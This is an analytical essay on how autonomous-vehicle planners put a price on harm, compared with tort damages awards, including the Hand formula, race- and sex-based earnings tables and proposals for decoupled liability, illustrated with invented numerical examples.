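# Separating the price an AI planner puts on harm from the compensation victims are owed

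## How planners and courts each put a number on harm

A planner is the part of an AI system that compares possible actions and picks the one with the best score. In a self-driving car, it decides when to brake, how much room to leave a cyclist and which lane to use. Nearly every option carries a small chance of hurting somebody, so the designer has to decide how to weigh that chance against a slower trip. The designer does this by setting a harm price, which is the cost, in money or equivalent units, that the planner's objective assigns to a given injury or death.

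Courts also put a number on harm, but they do it afterward, to compensate the victim. A company that wrongfully injures or kills someone owes damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and in the United States the amount depends heavily on what the victim would have earned. If an operator sets its planner's price on harm equal to the damages it expects to owe, the machine will therefore take less care around people with low earnings. One possible remedy is to leave every victim's damages as they are and change only the planner's number, through a uniform price, a minimum price or a limit on how unevenly the planner may spread risk. Its merits depend on how much it weakens deterrence, who can manipulate the numbers, and whether developers would adopt a price above what they actually pay.

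### How a planner scores an action

In its simplest form, the score of an action *a* is

score(*a*) = C(*a*) + Σᵢ pᵢ(*a*) × hᵢ

C(*a*) is the ordinary cost of the action in lost time, energy and discomfort during the ride, pᵢ(*a*) is the probability that the action harms person *i*, and hᵢ is the harm price for that person. The sum runs over everyone at risk, and the planner picks the action with the lowest total. Suppose waiting behind a cyclist costs 20 cents of time, while overtaking adds a one-in-ten-million chance of killing her. At a harm price of $1 million, the added risk costs 10 cents and the car overtakes, but at $5 million it costs 50 cents and the car waits.

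*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives an early version of this formula for cars that cannot avoid a crash. In its example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can swerve off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past and risk a worse collision if the bus does not correct itself. For each path, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability and adds up the results. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally. The obvious unit for severity is dollars, taken from insurance data, but Goodall saw that a car choosing between two vehicles to hit would then steer towards the cheaper one.

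Dramatic choices of this sort are rare. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, points out that a self-driving car makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, guided by reward or cost signals that engineers specify, so the moral choice is in the objective and hardly ever in a single emergency. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, a law review article on what courts can do about harmful machines, likewise expect the harm to come from choices about lane changes and following distances, made thousands of times a day. Each choice changes someone's risk only trivially, but the changes add up across a fleet.

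Recent planners keep the same structure. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) describes minimizing or constraining risk as established practice in motion planning, and notes that if severity is constant, only the probability of collision needs to be computed. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to retune a planner's costs as situations and instructions change. Its risk term penalizes the probability of collision and adds a very large fixed penalty, which works more like a prohibition than a price, whenever that probability passes a threshold.

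Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, define risk as expected collision severity and trade it against travel efficiency. Across 683 simulated scenarios, when the planner counted everyone's risk instead of only the car's, the car's risk cost rose by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and the risk cost for each other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The researchers had to assign by hand how well other road users could predict the car, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the changes is still informative because the vehicle and the road stayed the same while the planner's objective changed.

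None of these planners counts in dollars, but a designer who lets risk trade against time implicitly sets a price on harm. If a planner will accept a delay worth at most $1 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a death, its harm price is $1 million. These planners also do not use anyone's earnings. In the work of Tolksdorf and colleagues, severity depends on speeds, angles and the point of impact. None of these published designs prices people by their expected damages, so a planner that does is a prediction about where commercial incentives lead.

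A human driver may treat a red light as a command, but Lemley and Casey argue that engineers will mostly translate legal remedies into costs weighted by their probability. Running the light then carries a small chance of a fine and a somewhat larger chance of a crash and a damages claim, and the car runs it whenever the benefit exceeds the sum of these expected costs. Engineers could ban running red lights outright, but a ban fails when, for example, an oncoming truck makes running the light safer, and they cannot list every such exception in advance.

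### The Hand formula

Negligence law contains a very similar calculation. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left the evening before. To decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended, Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, used three variables: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for skipping a precaution if B < PL. Hand held that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

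Hand's test closely matches the planner's score. A precaution raises the ordinary cost C by B and lowers the probability of harm by P. A planner that minimizes its score takes the precaution exactly when B is less than P times the harm price. If the harm price equals L, the planner applies Hand's test to every action it considers. Lemley and Casey remark that this might sound like heaven to an economist, then list the reasons it will not work so smoothly.

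Hand described L as "the gravity of the resulting injury" but named no unit. If L is the damages a court would award, the standard of care depends on the victim's income, so the same lapse can be negligent near a surgeon and reasonable near a cleaner. Income no longer affects the standard if L is instead the physical injury, valued the same for every victim.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article on how to apply the Hand formula when many people share the burdens and the risks, records old complaints that the formula assumes life and bodily integrity can be measured in money, and that it ignores how rich or poor the parties are, with inegalitarian results. It also notes that companies and regulators still use the formula. Ford defended the design of its Pinto by comparing the $137 million cost of fitting an $11 safety feature to every car with $49.5 million in avoided damages,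 but the jury found Ford negligent. According to the article, Ford should first have compared the few dollars any one buyer would pay with the loss facing the person most at risk, instead of comparing only totals.

### How a damages award adds up

The economic part of an injury or wrongful-death award covers medical costs and lost earnings. The non-economic part covers pain and suffering and, in many death cases, the family's loss of companionship. Some American states cap the non-economic part for at least some kinds of claim.

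Betsey's *Compensating vs. Making One Whole* cites the US Supreme Court's statement in *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer* that damages should put the plaintiff where he would have been without the injury. Forensic economists, the expert witnesses who calculate damages, therefore start with what the victim earned, or what similar people earn, and project it over the victim's remaining working years. They usually allow for wage growth and convert the total to present value. Compensation based on the particular victim's losses, including lost earnings, is called individualized damages.

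A calculation with invented figures shows the effect. Two people of the same age die in the same crash, each with 25 working years ahead. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out wage growth, discounting and the victims' own living costs.

| | Victim 1 | Victim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings | $50,000 | $210,000 |
| Lost earnings over 25 years | $1,250,000 | $5,250,000 |
| Medical costs | $150,000 | $150,000 |
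| Non-economic loss | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Award | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

The whole $4 million difference comes from earnings. A cap on non-economic loss makes the awards proportionally more unequal, because it reduces the one large component that was equal for both victims. If the law limits non-economic loss to $250,000, both awards fall by $350,000, to $1.65 million and $5.65 million, and the larger is now 3.4 times the smaller instead of three times.

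Victims with identical pay can also receive different sums, because projections of lost earnings rely on statistical tables broken down by race and sex. Avraham (2015), in *Is Race and Sex Based Targeting Efficient*, identifies three such tables, for wages, life expectancy and expected working life. PropertyCasualty360's *It's hard to have a discussion about this* (2022) gives the example of a 30-year-old fast-food manager on $60,000 a year, killed by a drunk driver. His estimated lost earnings are $2,069,865 if he was white and $1,666,297 if he was Black. A child has no earnings record, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the tables. *Making Black Lives Matter*, an article on damages in civil rights suits, puts one Black boy's lost earnings at about $2.1 million, before inflation and discounting, and an otherwise identical white boy's at just under $3 million. Most civil rights suits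 settle, but the same tables influence the sums from which the parties start to bargain.

Avraham and Yuracko (2017) argue in *Torts and Discrimination* that when awards vary in this way, companies have a reason to direct risk towards the people and communities whose injuries cost less. A company can do this without intending any injury, by putting a hazardous activity where it expects to pay the least in damages.

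Some judges have refused to admit race- and sex-based figures. Goodman (2017), in *For What It's Worth*, traces these refusals from a ruling by Judge Weinstein, known as the McMillan rule. But even if every court did so, the two victims above would still receive $2 million and $6 million, because their awards are based on what each of them actually earned.

### From the award to legal exposure

A company deciding how careful to be does not look at the award alone. It looks at its legal exposure: what the operator or developer expects to pay for a harm, after allowing for the chance of being sued, the chance of being found liable, and the sharing of the bill. As a rough product,

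legal exposure = award × chance of a claim × chance of liability given a claim × share of the bill

Suppose, again with invented figures, that families bring a claim in 80 percent of such deaths, that 75 percent of claims succeed, and that the operator pays half of the $6 million award while a software supplier pays the rest. The operator's expected payment per death is then $6 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or $1.8 million. This is 70 percent less than the award, although none of the three discounts is extreme.

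The barge case is an example of this sharing. Hand held that if the barge's owner was at fault for the attendant's absence, it could recover a third of the damages for the sinking from the tug's owner and a third from the company that had chartered the tug, but had to bear the last third itself. Each company would bear only a third of the loss, although any one of them might have prevented all of it by being careful.

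With AI systems, more parties may share liability. Lemley and Casey list the firm that designed the robot, the firm that collected its training data, the owner and the user, and add that aftermarket modifications and open-source code complicate matters. They expect these parties to spend years blaming one another, and if a system kept learning after it was sold, courts may never establish who was at fault. They argue that even a perfectly rational firm takes account of a cost only if it expects the legal system to hold it liable.

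A firm's estimate of its legal exposure can be too low if it wrongly expects someone else to pay, or too high if it fears liability where none exists. The firm also has to predict what juries will award, and Lemley and Casey cite studies in which jurors disagreed over how to turn the severity of an injury into dollars. Punitive damages can push the payment above the victim's loss, so exposure is not necessarily below the award. But punitive damages are exceptional, while in ordinary accidents the chance of no claim, the chance of a failed claim and the division of the bill all lower exposure. Legal exposure excludes a company's other costs after an accident, such as lost sales.

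### Three numbers and two streets

A single death now involves three sums. The award is what the victim's family receives, the payment is what the defendant hands over, and the harm price is what the planner counts when it chooses an action.

These amounts are easy to confuse because ordinary practice links them. Tort law makes the award equal to the payment, since the plaintiff receives the damages the defendant pays. A planner built to minimize liability, like the robots in Casey's earlier work, then bases its harm price on the payment its operator expects to make. As a result, the victim's earnings affect the award, then the payment, and then the machine's behaviour.

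Each of those links is someone's decision. Legislators or courts could make a defendant pay a sum that differs from what the victim receives, which is called decoupled liability. A developer could instead give the planner a harm price that matches neither the payment nor the award, while the money changing hands stays the same. This is internal decoupling. It is possible because, according to Lemley and Casey, robots maximize whatever objective they are given, and money matters to that objective only if someone programs it to. The developer might then base the harm price on, for instance, the value of a statistical life, which regulators use to weigh safety measures.

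A two-street example with invented figures shows how the three sums differ. An operator runs delivery vehicles on street A and street B. Slowing down on either street costs it $450 a day in lost time and cuts the chance of a death there by 1 in 10,000 a day. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile at any harm price above $4.5 million ($450 ÷ 1/10,000). The streets differ only in who lives on them. The expected award for a death is $2 million on street A, where most people earn about as much as the first victim in the table, and $6 million on street B, where most earn about as much as the second. Assume for now that the operator is certain to pay the award in full, so its exposure equals the award.

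A planner that uses legal exposure as its harm price values the precaution at $200 a day on street A ($2 million ÷ 10,000) and $600 a day on street B. The precaution costs $450 a day, so the planner slows on street B and drives at full speed on street A. It needs only an average for the neighbourhood, not data about individual pedestrians. Driving at full speed on street A adds one expected death every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An operator with a hundred such streets would expect between three and four additional deaths a year.

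Assuming that payment is certain favours the people on both streets. Under a negligence rule that measured L by the award, a court would find the operator on street A reasonable, since $450 exceeds $200, and the exposure there would drop from $2 million to nothing. On street B, the discounts above would reduce the exposure to $1.8 million, less than half the $4.5 million at which slowing becomes worthwhile, so the planner would not slow on either street.

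## Keep the planner's price equal to what the firm will owe

The planner neglects street A because its harm price comes from the damages its operator expects to pay. One response is that developers should keep using legal exposure as the harm price, and anyone who dislikes the result should work to change the damages or the liability rules. Defenders predict that firms will minimize what they owe whatever ethicists recommend. They also argue that a planner chooses best when its costs are accurate. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own test.

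### Robots that minimize liability

Casey made the prediction in *Amoral Machines* (2017), in reply to machine ethicists, who wanted engineers to build explicit moral standards into robots. Casey argues that the law already settles who pays for an injury, and that a profit-maximizing firm will design its robots around that liability. His model comes from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 advised people trying to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who has no interest in ethics but still wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a firm reduces the harm it will have to pay for and has no financial reason to reduce any other harm.

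In Casey's example, six teenagers are playing a ball game beside a road. After a stray throw, five of them run after the ball into the path of a self-driving car, which could not detect them behind a row of parked cars. The car has no time to stop, so it must either hit the five or swerve so hard that it overturns with its passenger inside. Either choice will probably cause serious injury or death.

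Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm its car causes, whether or not anyone was careless. Compensating five teenagers would cost more than compensating one passenger, so the car swerves. Under contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness helped cause the accident recovers nothing. The teenagers ran into the road, so the firm would owe them nothing, but it would still owe the passenger's award if the car swerved. The car therefore drives into the five teenagers. Casey calls the two cases morally indistinguishable.

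Few American states still apply contributory negligence in full. *Automatorts* (Talley 2019), a draft paper on accident law for self-driving cars, lists Alabama, Maryland and Virginia among them. Most other states compare the fault of the two sides. In California and New York, a victim who was 60 percent at fault recovers 40 percent of the damages. In Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, a victim whose share of the fault passes a cutoff, usually around half, recovers nothing. The table extends Casey's example to these rules. It assumes an award of $2 million for each person hurt and a court that finds the teenagers 60 percent at fault and the firm 40 percent.

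| Liability rule | Owed if the car hits the teenagers | Owed if the car swerves | Cheaper manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $2 million | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $2 million | Hit the teenagers |
| Compared fault, no cutoff | $4 million | $2 million | Swerve |
| Compared fault, cutoff at half | $0 | $2 million | Hit the teenagers |

Casey's reversal therefore does not depend on a rule that has nearly died out. If firms plan as he predicts, the same car would swerve away from the teenagers in New York but hit them in Texas.

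Casey also assumes that all six injuries cost about the same. Individualized damages can change whom the car spares, even under strict liability. If the passenger's award is $6 million and each teenager's is $2 million, the car still swerves to avoid five teenagers, because $6 million is less than $10 million. But if there were only two teenagers, the car would hit them to spare the passenger, because their awards would total $4 million.

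Casey argues that anyone who finds such manoeuvres unacceptable should change the liability rule, because moral appeals to companies such as Google or Mercedes-Benz will achieve nothing. Voters, rather than engineering teams, would then decide through the law how robots behave. This democratic argument is the most attractive part of the position, because any harm price sets a rate at which strangers' safety is traded against passengers' time, and a developer that picks its own rate consults neither group.

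Casey is more confident in the prediction than his evidence justifies. His main real-world example is Tesla, which tied Autopilot's speed closely to the posted limit. He reads this as profit prevailing over ethics, but a firm that cared only about safety might have made the same choice. He concedes in a footnote that insurance, media backlash, technical limits and legal uncertainty distort a firm's incentives, though he thinks they would make robots' behaviour more complicated but no more ethical.

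He and Lemley discussed these complications over several pages in an article two years later. Programmers may resent the legal department or see no reason to consult it. A company may pay its divisions according to conflicting measures, and lost sales can outweigh damages.

Even if firms do minimize liability and therefore resist a higher harm price, it does not follow that a higher price would produce worse decisions. That claim depends on the argument about accuracy.

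### The objection to charging more than the harm costs

As with the red light, an engineer can code a legal remedy as a ban or as a cost. Lemley and Casey add that in a planner that works with probabilities, a ban amounts to an infinite cost. The machine follows the ban whatever the alternative, as a defendant must obey a court's injunction, while damages become a finite cost.

They prefer weights for nearly all purposes, and another of their examples shows why. A court orders a car never to risk hitting a pedestrian. The car could comply by leaving ordinary streets for a crowded freeway, where the added congestion might be worse than the very small risk it avoided.

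Lemley and Casey want the weight a planner puts on harm to be "cost based". Much of the law of remedies works on human psychology, through the fear of prison or the pain of giving up every dollar of profit. A planner responds to these penalties only as numbers, so Lemley and Casey would instead give it the actual cost of the harm it may cause. They argue that a planner that already counts its costs accurately will choose badly if someone adds the likelihood of punitive damages, which juries are apt to impose on firms that openly put a price on lives.

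An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. A car can take an ordinary street, with a 1-in-10-million chance of killing a pedestrian, or a freeway, with a 2-in-10-million chance of killing someone in another car. The trips are otherwise equal. If the planner prices every death at $5 million, the expected cost is 50 cents for the street and $1 for the freeway, so the car takes the street. Now suppose juries punish pedestrian deaths so heavily that the expected payment for one rises to $15 million. The street now has an expected cost of $1.50 and the freeway still $1, so the car takes the freeway, and the chance of a death doubles.

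The surcharge does this damage because it applies to only one kind of victim. If the price of every death tripled, the car would stay on the street. A uniform increase can distort the choice between safety and other goods, such as time, but it does not make the planner choose the more dangerous of two equally quick routes.

Lemley and Casey accept payments above the victim's loss where some harm goes undetected. The standard economic remedy, which they endorse, is to raise the penalty until the penalty times the chance of detection equals the harm. If courts catch one case in four, the firm pays four times the harm in each case they catch, so on average it still pays for exactly the harm it causes. They think this may suit robots better than people, because a machine can do the multiplication and nobody needs to worry about treating robots equally.

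The "cost" in this argument is therefore the harm to society, and the firm's payment is a way to give the planner that figure. Casey pointed out in 2017 that a liability-minimizing robot counts only the costs its firm expects to pay, whereas Hand's formula is meant to count a decision's real costs to society. An operator can use the accuracy argument to defend a price of $2 million on street A only if a death there really costs society $2 million.

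Lemley and Casey give reasons to doubt that awards measure harm. They describe the value of a life in court decisions as "all over the map". They note that federal agencies value a life at roughly $6 million to $9 million, while wrongful-death awards are typically a fraction of that. Courts also stop tracing the consequences of a wrongful act at some point and value pain and suffering erratically, and legislatures cap damages. Lemley and Casey respond in a footnote that if the law is failing to compensate plaintiffs properly, it should start doing so, and that courts should not multiply every award whether or not it falls short.

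### Paying for the life as well as the earnings

Proper compensation for a death would have to include a large loss that courts in most states leave out, the hedonic loss, which is the loss of life itself apart from any income. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein 2005) compares wrongful-death damages with the way American agencies value the lives that a safety rule would save. The agencies use a fixed sum per life, which represents the hedonic loss, and ignore the victim's earnings and the support that dependents lose. Courts in most states count lost income and usually lost support, but not the hedonic loss. The paper also notes that recent awards to successful plaintiffs had ranged from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions.

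Pressman, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, explains that if damages exist to repair a past wrong, leaving out the hedonic loss may be no mistake, since the victim is dead and arguably beyond compensation. But if damages also exist to prevent future deaths, he says, the omission makes deadly activities too cheap. He describes the value of a statistical life as the dominant framework among legal theorists for setting damages for this loss. American courts first accepted claims for hedonic loss in the 1980s, but such claims had not become routine in death cases by 2000.

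Suppose a legislature added $8 million for the life itself, a figure within the agencies' range, to every award. The award would rise from $2 million to $10 million on street A and from $6 million to $14 million on street B. If the operator pays in full, slowing down is worth $1,000 a day on street A and $1,400 a day on street B. Both figures exceed the $450 cost, so the vehicles slow on both streets.

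The larger award is now 1.4 times the smaller, down from three times, but the gap is still $4 million. A precaution costing $1,200 a day would be worth taking only on street B.

With the same discounts as before (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5), the operator expects to pay 30 percent of the award rather than all of it, which is $3 million on street A and $4.2 million on street B. Both amounts are below the $4.5 million at which slowing down becomes worthwhile, so the vehicles drive at full speed on both streets, even though the award on street A is five times what it was.

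Lemley and Casey would recover part of this loss by changing the rule on fault. They want the law to judge robots less by whether anyone behaved unreasonably and more by the harm the robots cause, though they would still compare a robot's behaviour with a careless human's. In the example, if strict liability made every claim succeed but the other two discounts stayed, the operator's exposure would be $4 million on street A and $5.6 million on street B, and the planner would slow down only on street B. A reform that brings exposure closer to harm can thus restore the original difference between the streets.

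Strict liability also has side effects. In Talley's model, it gives other people on the road less reason to protect themselves unless the rule includes a defence for the victim's carelessness. Even with that defence, the owner of a self-driving car bears the cost of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, which an ordinary driver, whom courts judge by negligence, does not. Some people would therefore keep driving themselves even where the automated car was the better choice.

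### Removing race and sex from the calculation

Avraham and Yuracko address a different inequality, which comes from the race- and sex-based tables. They propose a reform of how courts calculate damages, which they describe as feasible and low-cost. In an early draft, Avraham observes that under traditional law and economics, shifting risk towards people with smaller awards counts as efficient, and he suspects that scholars in the field would be embarrassed to admit it. By that standard, a planner that drives faster on street A is working correctly, which is awkward for anyone who wants the planner to copy awards.

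Yuracko and Avraham, in *Valuing Black Lives*, go further and argue that using race-based tables in court is unconstitutional. Their reasoning also casts doubt on sex-based tables, which face a somewhat easier constitutional test. But they do not dispute that the value of an injury, or of a life, may depend on what the victim could have earned. Courts could still group people by other characteristics that predict earnings.

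A federal trial judge had already accepted part of the constitutional argument. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (Weinstein, 2015), a mother sued her landlord over harm to her young son's nervous system, which she blamed on lead paint in their Brooklyn apartment. The landlord wanted to use statistics on Hispanic people to show that the boy was less likely to get a higher education, and so had lost less in future earnings. Judge Weinstein ruled that such statistics cannot be used to reduce a child's damages. According to the Michigan Journal of Race & Law's *Should ethnicity play a role in determining tort damages?*, he held that using them would violate due process and equal protection, and the jury awarded $2,005,000.

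The boy's prospects still mattered, and Weinstein looked for evidence of them in the family. Raw Story's *NYC landlord tries to reduce damages payment by saying Latino toddler wouldn't* reported that he noted the mother had a master's degree in fine arts, the father had a bachelor's degree, and both had been working. This is fairer than judging the child by his ethnicity, but it would presumably give less to a child with the same injury whose parents had left school at sixteen.

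Other courts have rejected the tables on narrower grounds. Trial Magazine describes *Reilly v. United States*, in which the judge saw no reason to shorten a woman's expected working life while women's participation in the labour market was changing. *Civil Rights in Ordinary Tort Cases* (Chamallas, 2005) had earlier collected American and Canadian decisions against the tables. Progress by lawsuit is slow and uneven, however, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

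A California statute, section 3361 of the Civil Code, has since 2020 forbidden courts to reduce damages for lost earnings or earning capacity because of a person's race, ethnicity or gender. The practice continued in much of the country. The Faculty Lounge's *Stop Using Race and Sex-Based Data to Calculate Personal Injury Damages* (2021) reports an opinion article in which Yuracko and Avraham still described the tables as typical. A year later, Avraham told PropertyCasualty360 that the practice persists because lawyers think of equality as a matter for public law, and seldom as one for private disputes over contracts and injuries.

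A ban on the tables most helps victims with no earnings record, such as children, but it can also help adults. The estimate for the Black fast-food manager in PropertyCasualty360's example would rise by about $400,000 if the court used the figure for a white manager on the same pay. If many people on street A are Black or children, the average award there would rise somewhat and the planner would take slightly more care.

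The ban does nothing about differences in individual earnings, so the two awards in the original example stay at $2 million and $6 million.

### Why proper compensation stays unequal

A legislature could not close this gap just by making compensation more accurate. Courts try to replace what each family lost, and a surgeon's family loses more income than a cleaner's. More accurate awards will reflect that difference in pay more closely, so a planner that copies them will take more care near the surgeon than near the cleaner.

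Whether this defeats the position depends on what the complaint about street A is. If it is that people there get too little protection, larger awards and stricter liability can fix that, provided the operator ends up paying enough of the money. If it is that their lives count for less than lives on street B, only equal awards would fix it, and that would mean giving up individualized damages. At a common award of $4 million, the high earner's family would not recover even the $5.25 million in lost earnings, while the low earner's family would receive twice its calculated loss.

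A defender can accept the inequality and argue that lost earnings are real losses, so a death on street B is a greater loss and a planner with limited time for caution should use it there first. This argument is consistent, but it depends on awards covering everything else a death destroys. If an award leaves out the loss of life itself, earnings make up a much larger share of the award than of the harm, so the planner exaggerates the difference between the two victims.

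Casey's democratic argument is also weaker here than in the case of the five teenagers. Courts and legislatures developed individualized damages to compensate families after an accident. No voter had to consider whether the same figures should decide how fast a vehicle passes through a poor neighbourhood. Voters could endorse or forbid that use, but an operator that copies the figures into its planner has no more consulted voters than one that sets its own price.

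Meanwhile, the vehicles on street A still drive at full speed. Weinstein ruled in July 2015, and PropertyCasualty360 was still reporting the use of race-based figures in April 2022. Over that period, an operator with a hundred streets like street A would have expected about 24 additional deaths. A nationwide ban on the tables on the day of the ruling would have prevented none of them in this example, because the award on street A is based on actual earnings there.

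## Change what the defendant pays and leave the victim's award alone

A common award of $4 million would underpay one family and overpay the other because a single sum has to compensate the family and also give the operator a reason to be careful. Decoupled liability sets what the operator pays separately from what the family receives. The family on street A could still receive $2 million while the operator pays $6 million and the state keeps the difference. If the operator is certain to pay, slowing down is then worth $600 a day on street A, the same as on street B. A planner that weighs harm by its operator's liability would therefore slow down on both streets.

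The idea should appeal to anyone who accepts Casey's prediction that firms minimize what they owe, because it wouldn't require persuading the operator to care about the people on street A. The economists who worked out the theory had a different aim, which was to reduce spending on lawsuits, and they mostly assumed that every victim suffers the same loss. Their work is still useful here because it shows what happens when a law changes the defendant's payment and the victim's award separately, including several ways the extra payment can fail to make anyone more careful.

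### Fewer suits, larger payments

Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, consider one injurer and many potential victims, who differ only in what a lawsuit would cost them. An injured person sues if the award, *x*, is larger than her own legal costs. A higher award therefore brings more suits, and F(*x*) stands for the share of victims who sue. Each suit costs the injurer a payment, *y*, plus its own legal costs, *b*. If the injurer spends *c* on care, and p(*c*) is the resulting chance of an accident, it chooses *c* to minimize

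*c* + p(*c*) × F(*x*) × (*y* + *b*)

The victim's award affects the injurer only by changing how many victims sue, while the amount the injurer pays in each suit has a direct effect. Many suits with small payments can therefore lead the injurer to take the same care as a few suits with large ones.

Polinsky and Che then count the costs to society, which are the cost of care, the harm from accidents and both sides' legal costs. They leave out the payment and the award, which only transfer money. If the law raises the payment and lowers the award so that F(*x*) × (*y* + *b*) stays the same, the injurer takes the same care and causes the same number of accidents. But fewer victims sue, so society spends less on lawyers. This improvement is possible whenever the payment can still rise, so the best payment is the highest that the injurer's wealth or a sense of fairness allows.

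An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. Victims' legal costs are spread evenly between zero and $200,000, and the injurer spends $20,000 defending each suit.

| | Award equals payment | Decoupled | Decoupled further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award to the victim | $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Payment by the injurer | $100,000 | $180,000 | $580,000 |
| Share of victims who sue | 50% | 30% | 10% |
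| Injurer's expected cost per accident | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Both sides' legal costs per accident | $35,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |

In the last column, legal costs have fallen by more than 90 percent, but nine victims in ten receive nothing and the tenth receives $20,000. In the model, this is not a loss. Polinsky and Che compare their result with the economist Gary Becker's argument that a state can save on policing by catching offenders rarely and fining them heavily. They accept that the same criticism applies to both, since courts hardly ever impose such severe fines. They add that a smaller payment may be better if injurers dislike risk.

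The best award is sometimes larger than the defendant's payment. When the possible harm is very large and the defendant already pays the maximum, the law can encourage more care only by getting more victims to sue, so the award has to rise and the government has to top it up. Polinsky and Che suggest a rule of thumb under which plaintiffs receive a fraction of the payment for small losses and a multiple of it for large ones. They warn that a top-up would tempt people to invent accidents.

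They also mention an older reason for decoupling, which fits a death on street A better than the saving on lawsuits does. Money does little to make up for some harms, such as pain, so as insurance the victim should receive relatively little. The injurer should still pay what the victim would have paid to avoid the harm. Meeting both conditions requires separate sums. For a death, a legislature could then charge the operator for the loss of the life itself without having to decide whether the family, which has lost income and companionship, should receive that money too.

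### How the award still affects care

The victim's award still influences the planner even when it is left unchanged. In Polinsky and Che's model, the award determines who sues, so exposure to liability can differ between two streets where the defendant would pay the same amount but victims would receive different awards.

Suppose the law sets the total payment for any death at $16 million. With the earlier discounts, the operator's exposure on street B is 30 percent of that, or $4.8 million, just enough to make the vehicles slow down. On street A the award is a third as large, so some families may decide a lawsuit is not worth the cost and distress. If 60 percent of them bring a claim instead of 80 percent, the exposure there is $3.6 million and the vehicles drive at full speed. The total payment would have to exceed $20 million for them to slow down there.

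An award of $2 million will usually justify a lawsuit, so the real gap in claims after a death may be smaller than this. It is probably larger for injuries, where a low earner's award may not cover the cost of suing.

A negligence rule can cancel the extra payment. Polinsky and Che assume strict liability in their main model. They argue that the result also holds under negligence, because firms are unsure what standard a court will apply and courts make mistakes about what firms did. But if a court measures the gravity of the injury by the victim's award, it will still find that the operator on street A behaved reasonably, and the operator will owe nothing whether the payment is set at $6 million or $60 million. A legislature that wanted the payment to protect people on street A would also have to change how the fault standard measures harm, or make liability strict.

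### What higher stakes do to a lawsuit

Polinsky and Che treat the cost of each suit as fixed, although people usually spend more on a case when more money depends on it. In *Special Levies on Punitive Damages*, Kahan and Tuckman (1995) let this spending vary and study laws that make plaintiffs give part of an award to the state. If a case goes to trial, such a levy reduces both what the plaintiff spends on it and what the defendant can expect to pay. These findings fit Polinsky and Che's argument, because a lower award still saves legal costs and a higher payment by the defendant could restore the lost deterrence. Kahan and Tuckman also find that some kinds of levy have no effect when a lawyer's interests differ from the client's.

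Choi and Sanchirico (2004), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, object that this covers only the plaintiff's side. A defendant facing a larger payment will hire better lawyers and more experts, so the extra deterrence raises legal costs. They cite a study in which median lawyer hours were more than two and a half times higher in cases worth over $500,000 than in smaller ones.

Their main argument concerns how much each dollar deters. If the defendant has an even chance of losing, raising the payment by $1 adds 50 cents to its expected loss. Cutting the award makes the plaintiff fight less hard, so the defendant becomes less likely to lose. A drop of one percentage point in that chance saves the defendant 50 cents when $50 is at stake, but $50,000 when $5 million is at stake. In a large case, the law may therefore have to raise the payment a great deal to make up for a small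 cut in the award, and the defendant's extra spending can exceed what the plaintiff saves.

Choi and Sanchirico conclude that plaintiffs should most likely keep all of what defendants pay when the stakes are high, the defendant is rich and the plaintiff's lawyer works for a share of the award. A family's lawsuit against a large developer of self-driving cars over a death would often meet these conditions. In an earlier draft, they suggest that courts could use filing fees to control the number of suits. Courts could then set the award and the payment to control how hard each side fights.

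This objection is strong against cutting the award, but weaker against raising the payment on street A while the award stays at $2 million. The family there has as much reason to fight as before. The operator would have three times as much at stake as the family, so it would spend more on its defence, and that would deter some families. Even so, the operator's expected loss would probably rise. As Choi and Sanchirico explain, a defendant spends on lawyers until another dollar saves only a dollar, so a little more spending barely changes its total loss, while it still owes the larger payment whenever it loses.

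### Settling without the state

Most cases never reach a verdict, and a settlement lets both sides avoid the extra payment. If a trial would cost the operator $6 million and give the family $2 million, both gain from any private deal between those figures. Suppose they settle for $4 million. The family receives twice its calculated loss, and the state receives nothing. The operator pays less than $4.5 million, so its vehicles still drive at full speed on street A.

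Polinsky and Che reach a more favourable result because they assume that the victim makes a single demand, which the injurer can only accept or reject. The victim then demands as much as a trial would cost the injurer, so settling does not weaken the injurer's incentive to take care. They concede in a footnote that if the injurer makes the offer instead, the settlement falls to the lowest sum the victim will accept, and the injurer takes less care. Where courts review settlements, as they often do in class actions, the law could also separate what the injurer pays in a settlement from what the victim receives.

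Several American states have tried a limited form of decoupling through split-recovery statutes, under which the state takes part of a punitive damages award. When Polinsky and Che wrote, plaintiffs kept 67 percent in Colorado, 40 percent in Florida and 25 percent in Iowa. Dodson (2000), writing on Alaska's statute, describes the purpose as reducing the plaintiff's windfall. These laws lower what the plaintiff receives without raising what the defendant pays, so they test only half of Polinsky and Che's proposal.

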